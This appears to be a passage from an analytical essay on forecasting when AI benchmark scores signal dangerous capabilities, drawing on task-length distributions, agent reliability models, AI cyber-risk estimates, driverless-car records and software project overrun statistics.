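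Designers often leave out easy tasks too. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, notes that many benchmarks consist of tasks chosen because current models do poorly on them compared with people. Without easy tasks, early scores are close to zero even if models can already do much of the work. If the remaining tasks cover only four doublings of length, the score can go from zero to 100 percent in 4*T*, a little over a year at the recent pace.

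The missing long tasks matter if a dangerous act requires work of that length, such as a project of several months. Even experts find it difficult to judge how much a model's ability to solve a hard task adds to the danger. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much more harm attackers could do with an AI model that solved a given benchmark task. The experts' estimates varied more for harder tasks.

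### What real task lengths look like

The best data come from the 96 tasks in METR's suite that Tadepalli analysed, all with lengths based on timed human attempts. A quarter take less than about six minutes, half less than 24 minutes, three quarters less than 1.3 hours and nine tenths less than 5.5 hours. A lognormal distribution with a spread of three doublings fits these figures well. It would also put about three of the 96 tasks above 18.5 hours, but none are that long. A likely reason is that METR rarely has timings for its longest tasks, which truncates the sample.

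Tadepalli instead assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a power law, and measures the share of working hours rather than the share of tasks. The estimated exponent is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon covers about 60 percent of the remaining hours. Cutting the remaining hours to a tenth then takes 2.5 doublings, or about nine months at the recent pace. Tadepalli's range for the exponent, from 0.52 to 1.87, gives times from almost two years down to six months.

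The central estimate depends on only 15 tasks. The exponent also rises from 0.52 to 0.73 to 1.31 as the cutoff for a "long" task moves from one hour to two and then four. A true power law has the same exponent at every cutoff, so a rising exponent suggests a lognormal or truncated distribution. Choosing a lognormal over a power law makes little difference for scores up to 99 percent. With a spread of three doublings, the wait between 90 and 99 percent is 3.1*T* under the lognormal and 3.3*T* under a power law with exponent 1. The difference is larger between 99 and 99.9 percent, where the wait is 2.3*T* under the lognormal and 3.3*T* under the power law.

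Whether one counts tasks or hours matters more. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, but they account for 74 percent of the total working time. A model that solved all the other tasks would score 84 percent by task count but only about a quarter by hours.

Real models become less reliable gradually as tasks get longer, which slows the last gains on a benchmark. If a model's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the wait between 90 and 99 percent on the lognormal benchmark is nearly five doublings, compared with about three if the model failed suddenly at a particular length.

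For work outside software, Tadepalli uses GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks reported how long they take, and other professionals checked the figures. A quarter of the tasks take up to two hours, half take up to four, and three quarters take up to eight. The longest takes 605 hours. A lognormal distribution with those quartiles would produce a task that long in fewer than one in a thousand benchmarks of this size. This favours a heavier tail, but the evidence is weak because it rests on a single task, whose length could have been badly estimated.

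Liu and colleagues used AI models' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, to estimate task lengths. The estimates are roughly lognormal, with most around 4 to 15 minutes and a tail that reaches 64 hours. Their statistical method starts with assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, which may partly explain this shape.

Esposito and Zhang make the most general claim in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper from May 2026 that appeared as a preprint in July. They write that difficulty in structured tests is approximately lognormal, with a long tail of items that few experts can answer, and that AI benchmarks increasingly show a similar pattern. They cite two textbooks on psychological testing for the claim about structured tests, but present no task-by-task results for the claim about AI benchmarks. Their only dataset covers the pay of about a thousand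 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work.

The lognormal claim itself also has a problem, because Esposito and Zhang rank tasks by how likely a competent expert is to answer correctly at the first attempt, and a ranking has no particular shape until someone chooses a scale. Task length in hours has a natural scale, but the textbooks are not evidence about how task lengths are distributed. METR finds roughly lognormal times when several people attempt the same task, but that is different from how lengths vary between tasks. Esposito and Zhang's main argument, that a benchmark's hardest unsolved items become its only useful ones, doesn't depend on the lognormal claim, but the 1.04*s* rule does, so a forecaster who wants to use the rule should rely on the METR data instead.

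### Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI

These distributions all describe how long tasks take people, but different tasks may be hard for AI models. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives two examples from 2025. The best models completed a little over 40 percent of a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, but they could find information in texts that would take most people days to read. If length is a poor predictor of difficulty for AI, a benchmark's longest tasks may not be the last ones that models solve.

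Over a wide range of lengths, though, human time predicts AI difficulty well. Liu and colleagues estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks only from which models solved them, and the logarithm of human time explained 81 percent of the variation in difficulty. These tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, which makes a strong relationship easier to find. On Cybench, the correspondence between estimated and actual human times was weaker, at 45 percent, even without the challenges that no model solved. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 completed 24 percent of the tasks under 45 minutes, 17 percent of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of the 17 longest.

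Other evidence also shows that tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for AI models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of studies in which language models marked short written answers, found that models did not reliably do worse on the questions where human markers disagreed. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) tried to predict the difficulty of problems from the internal activity of 60 models. They could predict human ratings of difficulty much more accurately than ratings based on AI performance. As they trained one small model to do better at mathematics, the ratings based on AI performance became even harder to predict. A ranking of tasks by their difficulty for today's models may therefore be out of date for the next ones.

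Designers' difficulty labels are an unreliable substitute. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) compares difficulty labels with success rates on several sets of computer tasks. In the sets with artificially generated tasks, success fell mainly at the hardest level, which contained few tasks. A benchmark with five labelled levels may therefore have only two that differ in difficulty for a model. Labels produced by AI models can also be unreliable. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models misjudged which questions students find hard, and that their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results.

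Researchers can measure difficulty by the number of attempts a model needs instead of by human time. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that, on many tasks, the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts falls in proportion to *k*^(−α). This happens when a benchmark has enough problems on which the model's chance of success is close to zero. The exponent α is commonly below 1. If it is 0.5 and a tenth of the problems remain after ten attempts, getting down to a hundredth takes 1,000 attempts. Difficulty measured in attempts therefore often follows a power law, with a heavier tail than the exponent of 1 used above would give. But these studies give the same model more attempts, and a better model may solve in one attempt a problem that its predecessor could not solve in a thousand.

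Scores on a benchmark's easier problems give little information about this tail. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that results after many attempts depend almost entirely on the hardest problems. Knowing whether a model solves an easier problem 25 or 75 percent of the time therefore hardly helps to predict those results.

Koopman (2018), who works on the safety of self-driving cars, illustrates the same difficulty with two imaginary worlds. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, so a billion miles of testing reveals each kind about ten times and engineers can fix them all. In the other there are 100,000 kinds, each a thousand times rarer. The same testing reveals 1 percent of them, and fixing those improves the record from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01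 million. Because the failure rate before the fixes is the same in both worlds, engineers cannot use it to tell which one they are in. Koopman tentatively suggested that real roads are like the second world, with a heavy tail of rare surprises.

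## Whether the threshold requires every step to succeed or only one attempt

A benchmark score is an average over many separate tasks, but few harmful acts consist of a single task done once. Some require every step in a long series to succeed, while others require only one success in many attempts. At the same score, a model can be far below the threshold for the first kind of act and well above it for the second. Assumption 2 puts the danger at a score of 100 percent without accounting for this difference.

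### A chain of steps

Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, a model completes each step with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attack. If success at one step doesn't change the odds at the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^20. That is about 1 percent when *p* is 80 percent, 12 percent when *p* is 90 percent, 36 percent when *p* is 95 percent, and 82 percent when *p* is 99 percent.

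A model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time still fails at this attack almost two times out of three, so a forecaster who sees that score could overestimate how close the danger is. Raising the success rate on each step from zero to 95 percent raises the attack's chance of success to only 36 percent, and the last five points add the remaining 64 percentage points. An attacker who accepts even odds needs a success rate of 96.6 percent on each step.

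### Repeated attempts

If one success is enough, the probability of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the probability of success on each attempt. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance. A forecaster who reads a score of 5 percent as "95 percent still to go" will therefore place the danger much too far in the future.

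Making 50 attempts is no better than making one if the attacker can't tell good results from bad ones. An imperfect check helps only partly. If 5 percent of attempts succeed, and the check passes every good result and also 5 percent of the bad ones, about half of the results that pass are bad. The attacker also has to be able to try again after a failure. A program that doesn't run sets an attacker back a few minutes, but a failed intrusion may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory procedure may use up weeks of work and scarce materials.

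Retries can also make a long chain of steps likely to succeed. At 50 percent per step, a 20-step attack succeeds about once in a million tries. If the attacker can check each step and attempt it up to ten times, each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and the whole attack succeeds 98 percent of the time.

### When steps and attempts are not independent

All these figures assume independence. Without it, a chain of 20 steps at 95 percent each could succeed anywhere between 0 and 95 percent of the time, reaching 95 percent if the steps always succeed or fail together. In a less extreme case, a model never fails a step against half of all targets and completes each step 90 percent of the time against the other half. It still averages 95 percent per step, but it completes 56 percent of the attacks instead of 36 percent.

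The same kind of correlation lowers the odds that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If a model always solves 5 percent of problems and never solves the rest, it is no more likely to solve a given problem in 50 attempts than in one.

AI models tend to repeat their successes and failures on a given task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83 percent of cases in METR's repeated tests, a model either succeeded on all its attempts at a task or failed on all of them. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60 percent. The 92 percent figure is therefore too high for an attacker who needs to break into one particular system. It is more realistic for an attacker who will settle for any of 50 different systems, because a model that keeps failing against one may do well against another.

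### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, applied the arithmetic of chains to METR's data on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent runs the same risk of a mistake that ruins it, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which equals its 50 percent time horizon *T*50:

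probability of success = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *T*50)

Doubling the length of a task, measured by the time a person needs to do it, squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-day task. Ord argued that this pattern would arise if long tasks consisted of many subtasks that all had to succeed and agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

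The data came from 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord's curve fitted them about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, though Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's formula gives it an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives 80 percent horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, while the formula makes them about three times shorter. METR had too few tasks to measure horizons at 95 percent with any confidence.

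If the formula holds at higher reliability, the 90 percent horizon is a seventh of the 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon is a seventieth, and each additional nine (99.9 percent, then 99.99 percent) divides the horizon by ten. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the 99 percent horizon reaches any given length about 22 months after the 50 percent horizon does, and each additional nine takes another year.

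How much this delay matters depends on what the model is for. Under the half-life model, an agent with a horizon of one working week completes a four-week project 6 percent of the time, too rarely for most employers to use it. But someone who can run 50 independent attempts and recognise a success would have a 96 percent chance of getting at least one.

### Later tests of the half-life model

The people in METR's study did not fit a constant hazard rate. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the curve combines results from people of different ability.

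In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate for AI agents too. He accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra number, *k*, which equals 1 if the risk of failure is constant and is below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, typically about 0.6, and the value for people was about 0.37. Agents would then do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. With a *k* of 0.6, the 99 percent horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50 percent horizon, while the half-life model puts it at about a seventieth.

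METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives 99 percent horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are "deeply uncertain".

Zhao's November 2026 paper challenges the evidence for a falling risk. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are easy for their length, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. An agent then completes 74 percent of ten-minute tasks and 44 percent of two-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the ten-minute result would predict only 3 percent for two-hour tasks. The risk appears to fall as tasks get longer, but only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Zhao also simulated data in which the risk was constant within each task but differed between tasks. A Weibull curve fitted to these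 data had a *k* of 0.53, close to what the earlier analysis had found for real agents.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao compared how often one attempt succeeds with how often two attempts at the same task both succeed, and found no evidence for any model that the risk of failure falls during a task. For the five best models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a long task is a continuation of a short one. This cannot be tested with METR's data, because METR never gave models the same task at several lengths.

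So a constant risk within each task is still possible. The uncertainty matters little for forecasts at 50 percent reliability, where the curves nearly coincide. For a threshold that needs 99 percent, it can shift the forecast by about 16 months at the recent pace, because a factor of 20 in the horizon is 4.3 doublings.

### Reliability on easy questions

Easy questions test high reliability more directly, because models can answer them many times at little cost. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find straightforward, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

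The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 86 percent, with a range of 80.5 to 92.4 percent. When one success in four tries was enough, all five scored 100 percent. The models and questions were the same, so the scores differed only because the definition of success changed.

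Some of the drop is arithmetic, because four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time are all right only 89 percent of the time. The questions also make models look less reliable than they are on easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. A chain of steps that depends on reading images would therefore fail more often than the overall score suggests.

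### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, the threshold is a level of reliability. Every trip is a long chain of decisions, and a car can't retry after a crash. Waymo reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles that human drivers had to take over from its test cars 124 times in about 636,000 miles in 2016. The cars drove more than 99.9 percent of those miles without help, but Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

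Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). At that volume, a success rate of 99.9 percent per ride would mean more than 500 failures a week. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

Despite that record, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. Koopman had warned in 2018 about this kind of rare situation, which hardly affects an average over millions of ordinary miles.

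Driverless cars are good evidence that the last fraction of a percent of reliability can take years to achieve when a capability is useless without it. This evidence doesn't apply well to a capability that an attacker can use even if it fails 49 times out of 50.

### From benchmark tasks to the steps of an attack

Real cyberattacks involve both chains of steps and repeated attempts. The cyber-risk model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 is meant to account for both. It covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, it calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The number of attempts accounts for retries, while the probability of success reflects the chain of steps within each attempt.

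Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 kinds, such as gaining initial access to a network. They assume the attacker has to succeed at every step in a scenario. Experts estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous one has succeeded, so multiplying the estimates doesn't require the steps to be fully independent.

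When a step can be done by more than one method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates its chance of success differently depending on whether the attacker can try them all. If two methods work 30 and 20 percent of the time, and the attacker can try both independently, the step succeeds 44 percent of the time. If using one rules out the other, for example because of the risk of exposure, the step succeeds at most 30 percent of the time.

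Experts use the benchmarks to estimate how much AI would help an attacker. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. For each step, Murray and colleagues choose the more relevant benchmark and pick five of its tasks, from easy to hard. They then ask experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed at the step with a model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty more than nine times in ten but mostly fails at harder ones. The answers show how the probability of success at the step rises with the model's ability. A computer simulation then combines the steps and includes the experts' uncertainty in the total.

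The best scores at the time were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. With AI at that level, the estimated damage was already higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it was higher still for a model that could reliably do every task. On these estimates, the danger grows gradually and begins well before a model reaches a full score, contrary to Assumption 2.

The evidence for this is thin. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Murray and colleagues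 advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They do not measure risk by a model's overall percentage, objecting that benchmark results in isolation leave out how capabilities combine, how attackers behave, what the target is and which path leads to the harm. In a hypothetical attack with five steps that must all succeed, a model completes each of four steps 90 percent of the time and the fifth 5 percent of the time, so the attack succeeds 3 percent of the time. If the next model gains nine points on each of the four easy steps, the attack succeeds 5 percent of the time. If it gains all 36 of those points on the fifth step instead, the attack succeeds 27 percent of the time. The average over the five steps rises from 73 to 80 percent in both cases.

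The simulated experts described a bottleneck of this kind in attacks on large infrastructure. They thought that the models of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to do all the benchmark tasks probably could. Other bottlenecks may lie outside the benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), though several scenarios depend on it.

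Measuring a model by the hardest task it can solve, instead of by its percentage score, also has drawbacks. Models don't solve tasks in a strict order of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had to approximate when they placed real models on the scale. And under the nine-in-ten rule, a model that solves a harder task one time in 20 counts as mostly failing at it, even if an attacker could try 50 times.

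## How far software projects overrun their estimates

Since the 1980s, researchers have compared software managers' estimates with what their projects actually took. Managers usually make these estimates before anyone knows everything the work involves, and someone forecasting a capability threshold is in a similar position.

The comparisons measure cost in money, effort in hours of work, and schedule in calendar time. A manager who doubles the staff halfway through may finish on time but far over budget. An overrun is the excess as a percentage of the estimate, so a project estimated at 10 months that takes 15 has a schedule overrun of 50 percent, and its ratio of actual to estimated time is 1.5. A forecast about a capability threshold is a date, so schedule overruns are the closest comparison, but most of the data concerns cost.

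### Surveys of software managers

Moløkken and Jørgensen, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, collected ten surveys from 1984 to 2002. They concluded that 60 to 80 percent of projects overran on effort, schedule or both, and that the average overrun in cost and effort was probably 30 to 40 percent.

Only one survey in the review reported the size of schedule overruns. It dates from 1984 and covers 72 projects at 23 large American organizations. Sixty-one percent of the projects went over budget and 65 percent finished late. The schedule overrun was 22 percent, and the median cost overrun was 34 percent.

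A median doesn't show how large the worst overruns are. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) lists a mean cost overrun of 67 percent for the same survey and a maximum of more than 500 percent. It also lists the 33 percent average from a Canadian survey as an overrun in effort, measured in person-days, while Moløkken and Jørgensen count it as a cost overrun. The familiar "30 to 40 percent" therefore combines medians and means of both cost and effort overruns.

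The share of projects that overrun is also a poor guide to how far they overrun. In a Dutch survey, 70 percent of projects went over budget, but only 28 percent overran by a tenth or more. Among projects that took more than 200 person-months, 55 percent overran by more than a tenth. The American survey did not find that larger projects overran more.

None of the ten surveys used a random sample, and the response rates Moløkken and Jørgensen could find ranged from 22.5 to 51.4 percent. Managers may also play down their own overruns. Still, in the later paper *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (2014), Jørgensen gives a similar average overrun of around 30 percent for cost and effort and sees little improvement since the 1980s.

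### The dispute over the CHAOS report

The first CHAOS report, published in 1994 by the consultancy Standish Group, gave a much larger figure. It classed 16 percent of projects as successful and 52.7 percent as "challenged", meaning that they were finished but late, over budget or missing features. People quote the average cost overrun of the challenged projects as either 89 or 189 percent.

Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, traced the confusion to Standish's own publications. Standish wrote in one passage that projects would overrun their estimates by 189 percent, and in another that they would cost 189 percent of their estimates, which is an overrun of 89 percent. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown of overruns by size, they got about 89 percent. They also checked 50 web documents that cited the figure and found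 that half gave an overrun of 189 percent and half implied one of 89 percent.

Even 89 percent is more than twice what the other surveys found, likely in part because Standish had asked IT executives to "share failure stories". Its reports also don't mention projects that came in under budget, so it may have counted them as having no overrun, which would raise the average. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how Standish had selected its projects, the company replied that telling them would be like giving away its business. They gave good reasons not to use the figure, though they could not prove it wrong.

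Standish later reported average cost overruns of 142 percent in 1996, 69 percent in 1998 and 43 percent in 2002. Jørgensen thinks the average fell because Standish chose more representative projects, not because estimates improved. The original figure made bad results look normal. A report on one project with a 146 percent cost overrun said this was not so bad, because the industry average was 189 percent.

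*The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (Eveleens and Verhoef, 2010) applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened in the organizations. The definitions penalize only estimates that turn out too low, so a manager can look accurate by always estimating high.

### Whether estimates improve as the work goes on

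Most of these studies compare an early estimate with the final result. A forecaster whose benchmark stands at 80 percent is estimating late in the process, and might hope that late estimates are more accurate. Many software managers believe this because of a diagram called the cone of uncertainty.

Construx's *The Cone of Uncertainty* puts the error in estimates made at the start of a software project at up to a factor of four in either direction, so a project that will take a year might be estimated at three months or four years. Once the team has a first draft of the requirements, the factor is about two, and it keeps shrinking until delivery.

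Steve McConnell's 1996 book made the cone popular. *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), published by his firm Construx, describes the ranges as errors "found in estimates created by skilled estimators". In Leanpub's *The Cone of Uncertainty*, Laurent Bossavit, who had taught the cone to software engineers, traced the diagram to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm. According to a footnote in the textbook, Boehm set the ranges "subjectively". McConnell later called the cone a best case and added a "cloud" of uncertainty that can last until the end of a badly run project.

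*Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) tested the idea with records from Landmark Graphics, a software company in Houston. Flyvbjerg and colleagues summarize the results for 106 projects, which on average took twice as long as first estimated. The ratios of actual to estimated time roughly followed a lognormal distribution, and the highest was about 6.7. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this "close to a 700% overrun", but a ratio of 6.7 is an overrun of 570 percent. The same mistake produced the two CHAOS figures. Little found that the range of uncertainty was "nearly identical throughout the project".

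Derek Jones reanalysed Landmark's data, 882 estimates from 121 completed projects, in Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project*. Jones pointed out that the upper edge of the cone has to close even if managers learn nothing. An estimate of a project's total length can't be shorter than the time already spent, so

actual time ÷ estimated time ≤ 1 ÷ fraction of the project completed

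Ten months into a project that will last 20 months, nobody can estimate a total below ten months, so the ratio of actual to estimated duration can't exceed 2. After 18 months, it can't exceed 1.11. If the manager then expects to finish in two weeks, the estimate of the total is only about 8 percent too low, but the remaining two months are four times as long as the manager expects.

Because of this limit, Little's constant range can't apply to a project's total length all the way to the end, but it can apply to the time remaining. The forecaster's "one year to go" is also an estimate of time remaining. If benchmark forecasts behave like Landmark's, that estimate is no more reliable, in proportion to its length, at a score of 80 percent than at a score of 20 percent.

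The Landmark data also has problems. It comes from one company, and its new estimates reflect office politics as well as new information. Jones notes that revising a schedule makes managers look bad, so they have a reason to delay revising it. Jones also measures a project's completeness as the time spent divided by the project's final length, which nobody knows until the project is over.

### The heavy tail in cost

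Researchers need a large sample to see how common extreme overruns are. Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, about half from companies and half from US government agencies. They had both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project came in exactly on budget, but the mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8.

The paper also stated that 26.5 percent of the observations were in the tail. This is the share of over-budget projects that cost more than twice their budgets, though readers could easily take it as a share of all projects. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) reported that 1,870 of the 4,677 projects went over budget (40 percent) and 495 cost more than twice their budgets (11 percent).

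Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the overruns of those 495 projects, which all more than doubled their budgets, follow a power law. The share whose ratio of cost to budget exceeds *x* is about (*x* ÷ 2)^−1.3. On this curve, 41 percent of the 495 cost more than four times their budgets and 12 percent more than ten times. Their average ratio is about 8.7, so they make up 11 percent of all the projects and account for roughly half of the overall mean of 1.8. One small project, which went from $1,500 to $425,000, adds 0.06 to that mean.

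Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had schedule data for 962 projects and effort data for 158, and fitted power laws to both. The exponents below are for the share of projects above a given ratio. They are one lower than the exponents in the paper, which are for the probability density. The last column is the chance that a project already in the tail ends up at twice its current ratio or more.

| Measure | Projects | Ratio at which the tail starts | Exponent | Chance of doubling again |
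|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 1.3 | 41% |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 1.6 | 33% |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 2.3 | 20% |

Extreme delays are therefore much rarer than extreme cost overruns. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) found a similar difference among 1,355 public-sector IT projects. The typical project met its budget but took 24 percent longer than planned. Among the 18 percent of projects that ran more than a quarter over budget, the median cost overrun was 130 percent and the median delay was 41 percent. Anyone who uses cost overruns to estimate how far a forecast date might slip will expect too many extreme delays.

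Even on the schedule curve, the likely remaining wait can grow as a project runs later. Suppose a project planned for 12 months is still going after 15. It has an even chance of finishing by about month 20, five months later. If it is still going after 24 months, it has an even chance of finishing by about month 32, eight months later.

The evidence for a power law is stronger for cost overruns than for schedule overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that a power law fitted the cost data clearly better than a lognormal distribution. For schedules, they report only that a test did not reject a power law, and Little found that a lognormal described Landmark's delays. Cost data from outside software also has a heavy tail. Smart (2012), working at the US Missile Defense Agency, found in *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk* that both normal and lognormal curves underestimate how often extreme cost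 growth occurs.

Data from Flyvbjerg and colleagues supports the claim that an average cost overrun from a few dozen IT projects is unreliable, because it depends on whether the sample happens to include a disaster. They also make the stronger claim that the average "does not exist". With a heavy enough tail, the average keeps rising as the sample grows and never settles, but this happens only when the tail's exponent is 1 or less, and their main estimate is 1.3. The estimate falls below 1 only when they fit the curve to projects that cost at least seven to 19 times their budgets, and there are only about a hundred of those.

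### Faults that spread from one component to others

Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that the tail comes from connections between the parts of an IT system. If one component has to change, those that depend on it may have to change too. They compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

They tested the idea by simulating 5,000 projects, each with 300 components budgeted at one unit of cost each. About half the components had no effect on any other, most of the rest affected between one and five others, one affected 25 and one affected 75. In each run, a randomly chosen component overran by between 0.1 and 280 units. The same overrun then spread to every component connected to it, then to every component connected to those, and so on. The total costs had a tail exponent of about 1.5, close to the 1.3 in the real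 data.

But the simulated tail starts at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget for real projects. On average, about 18 percent of simulated projects were in this tail, while only 11 percent of real projects even doubled their costs. The simulation therefore produces far too many extreme overruns, partly because of its assumptions. Flyvbjerg and colleagues took the upper limit of 280 from the worst project in their data, and they passed each overrun on at full size because they knew of no theory or data on how much it should shrink. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on real projects, so the simulation shows only that spreading faults can produce a heavy tail, not that they caused the one in the real data.

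If the mechanism is real, the number of finished components is a less reliable measure of progress. A project with 270 of its 300 components done looks 90 percent complete, but a fault in component 271 might force the team to redo 50 of the others. A model's solved benchmark tasks normally stay solved when it fails another task, so benchmark scores have no close counterpart to this cause of delay.

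### Projects and errors missing from the records

The data from Landmark and from Flyvbjerg and colleagues covers only completed projects, which leaves out some of the worst forecasts. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe a British project, begun in 1996, to change how 17 million people received their benefits through post offices. By the end of that year, its managers had extended the system's development time from seven months to twelve. The government abandoned the project in May 1999, when the latest forecast put it three years behind schedule and 30 percent over budget. A study of completed projects would exclude it because it was never finished.

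The companies in the 2022 data may also be better than average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues asked 367 firms for records, and the 29 that agreed all formally tracked their estimates and results. This may be one reason only 40 percent of their projects went over budget, compared with more than 60 percent in the older surveys. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also used the estimate in the final business case, and a study that used an earlier, rougher estimate could find larger overruns in the same projects.

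Some overruns come from how clients choose suppliers. Suppose five firms bid for a contract, and their estimates scatter evenly around the true cost. The client picks the lowest bid, so the project overruns even though the firms were right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. Jørgensen reports that underestimation is most common in competitive bidding, while in-house projects show no tendency to be underestimated and are sometimes overestimated. People who forecast by extrapolating benchmark scores aren't bidding for a contract, so typical software overruns probably overstate how optimistic their forecasts will be.

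The records also hide estimates that were too high. Jones points out that managers who suspect they have been given too much time have an incentive to keep it in case something goes wrong. Work then expands to fill the schedule, and a project that could have finished in eight months takes the planned twelve. AI developers have no reason to hold a model back until a forecast date, so an AI capability can arrive earlier than forecast, an error that software records would rarely show.

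Finally, the size of a project's overrun doesn't show when it began, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues had no data on whether overruns arise early or late. A project that took twice its estimate may have fallen behind in the first month, or only after its managers had reported it 90 percent complete.

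## Why software projects stay "90 percent complete", and what earned value misses

Programmers have long joked that projects fall behind at the end. According to a rule by Tom Cargill of Bell Labs, the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the last 10 percent takes the other 90 percent. These shares of time add up to 180 percent, so a project planned for ten months takes 18. After nine months, the manager expects to finish in one more month, but the project needs another nine.

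Bentley printed the rule in *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, a September 1985 magazine column, among dozens of one-line sayings from readers, and advised treating them all with some skepticism. The dictionary entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule* pairs it with early British computer scientist Douglas Hartree's maxim that the time left to finish a project tends to stay constant.

### Underestimates and invisible progress

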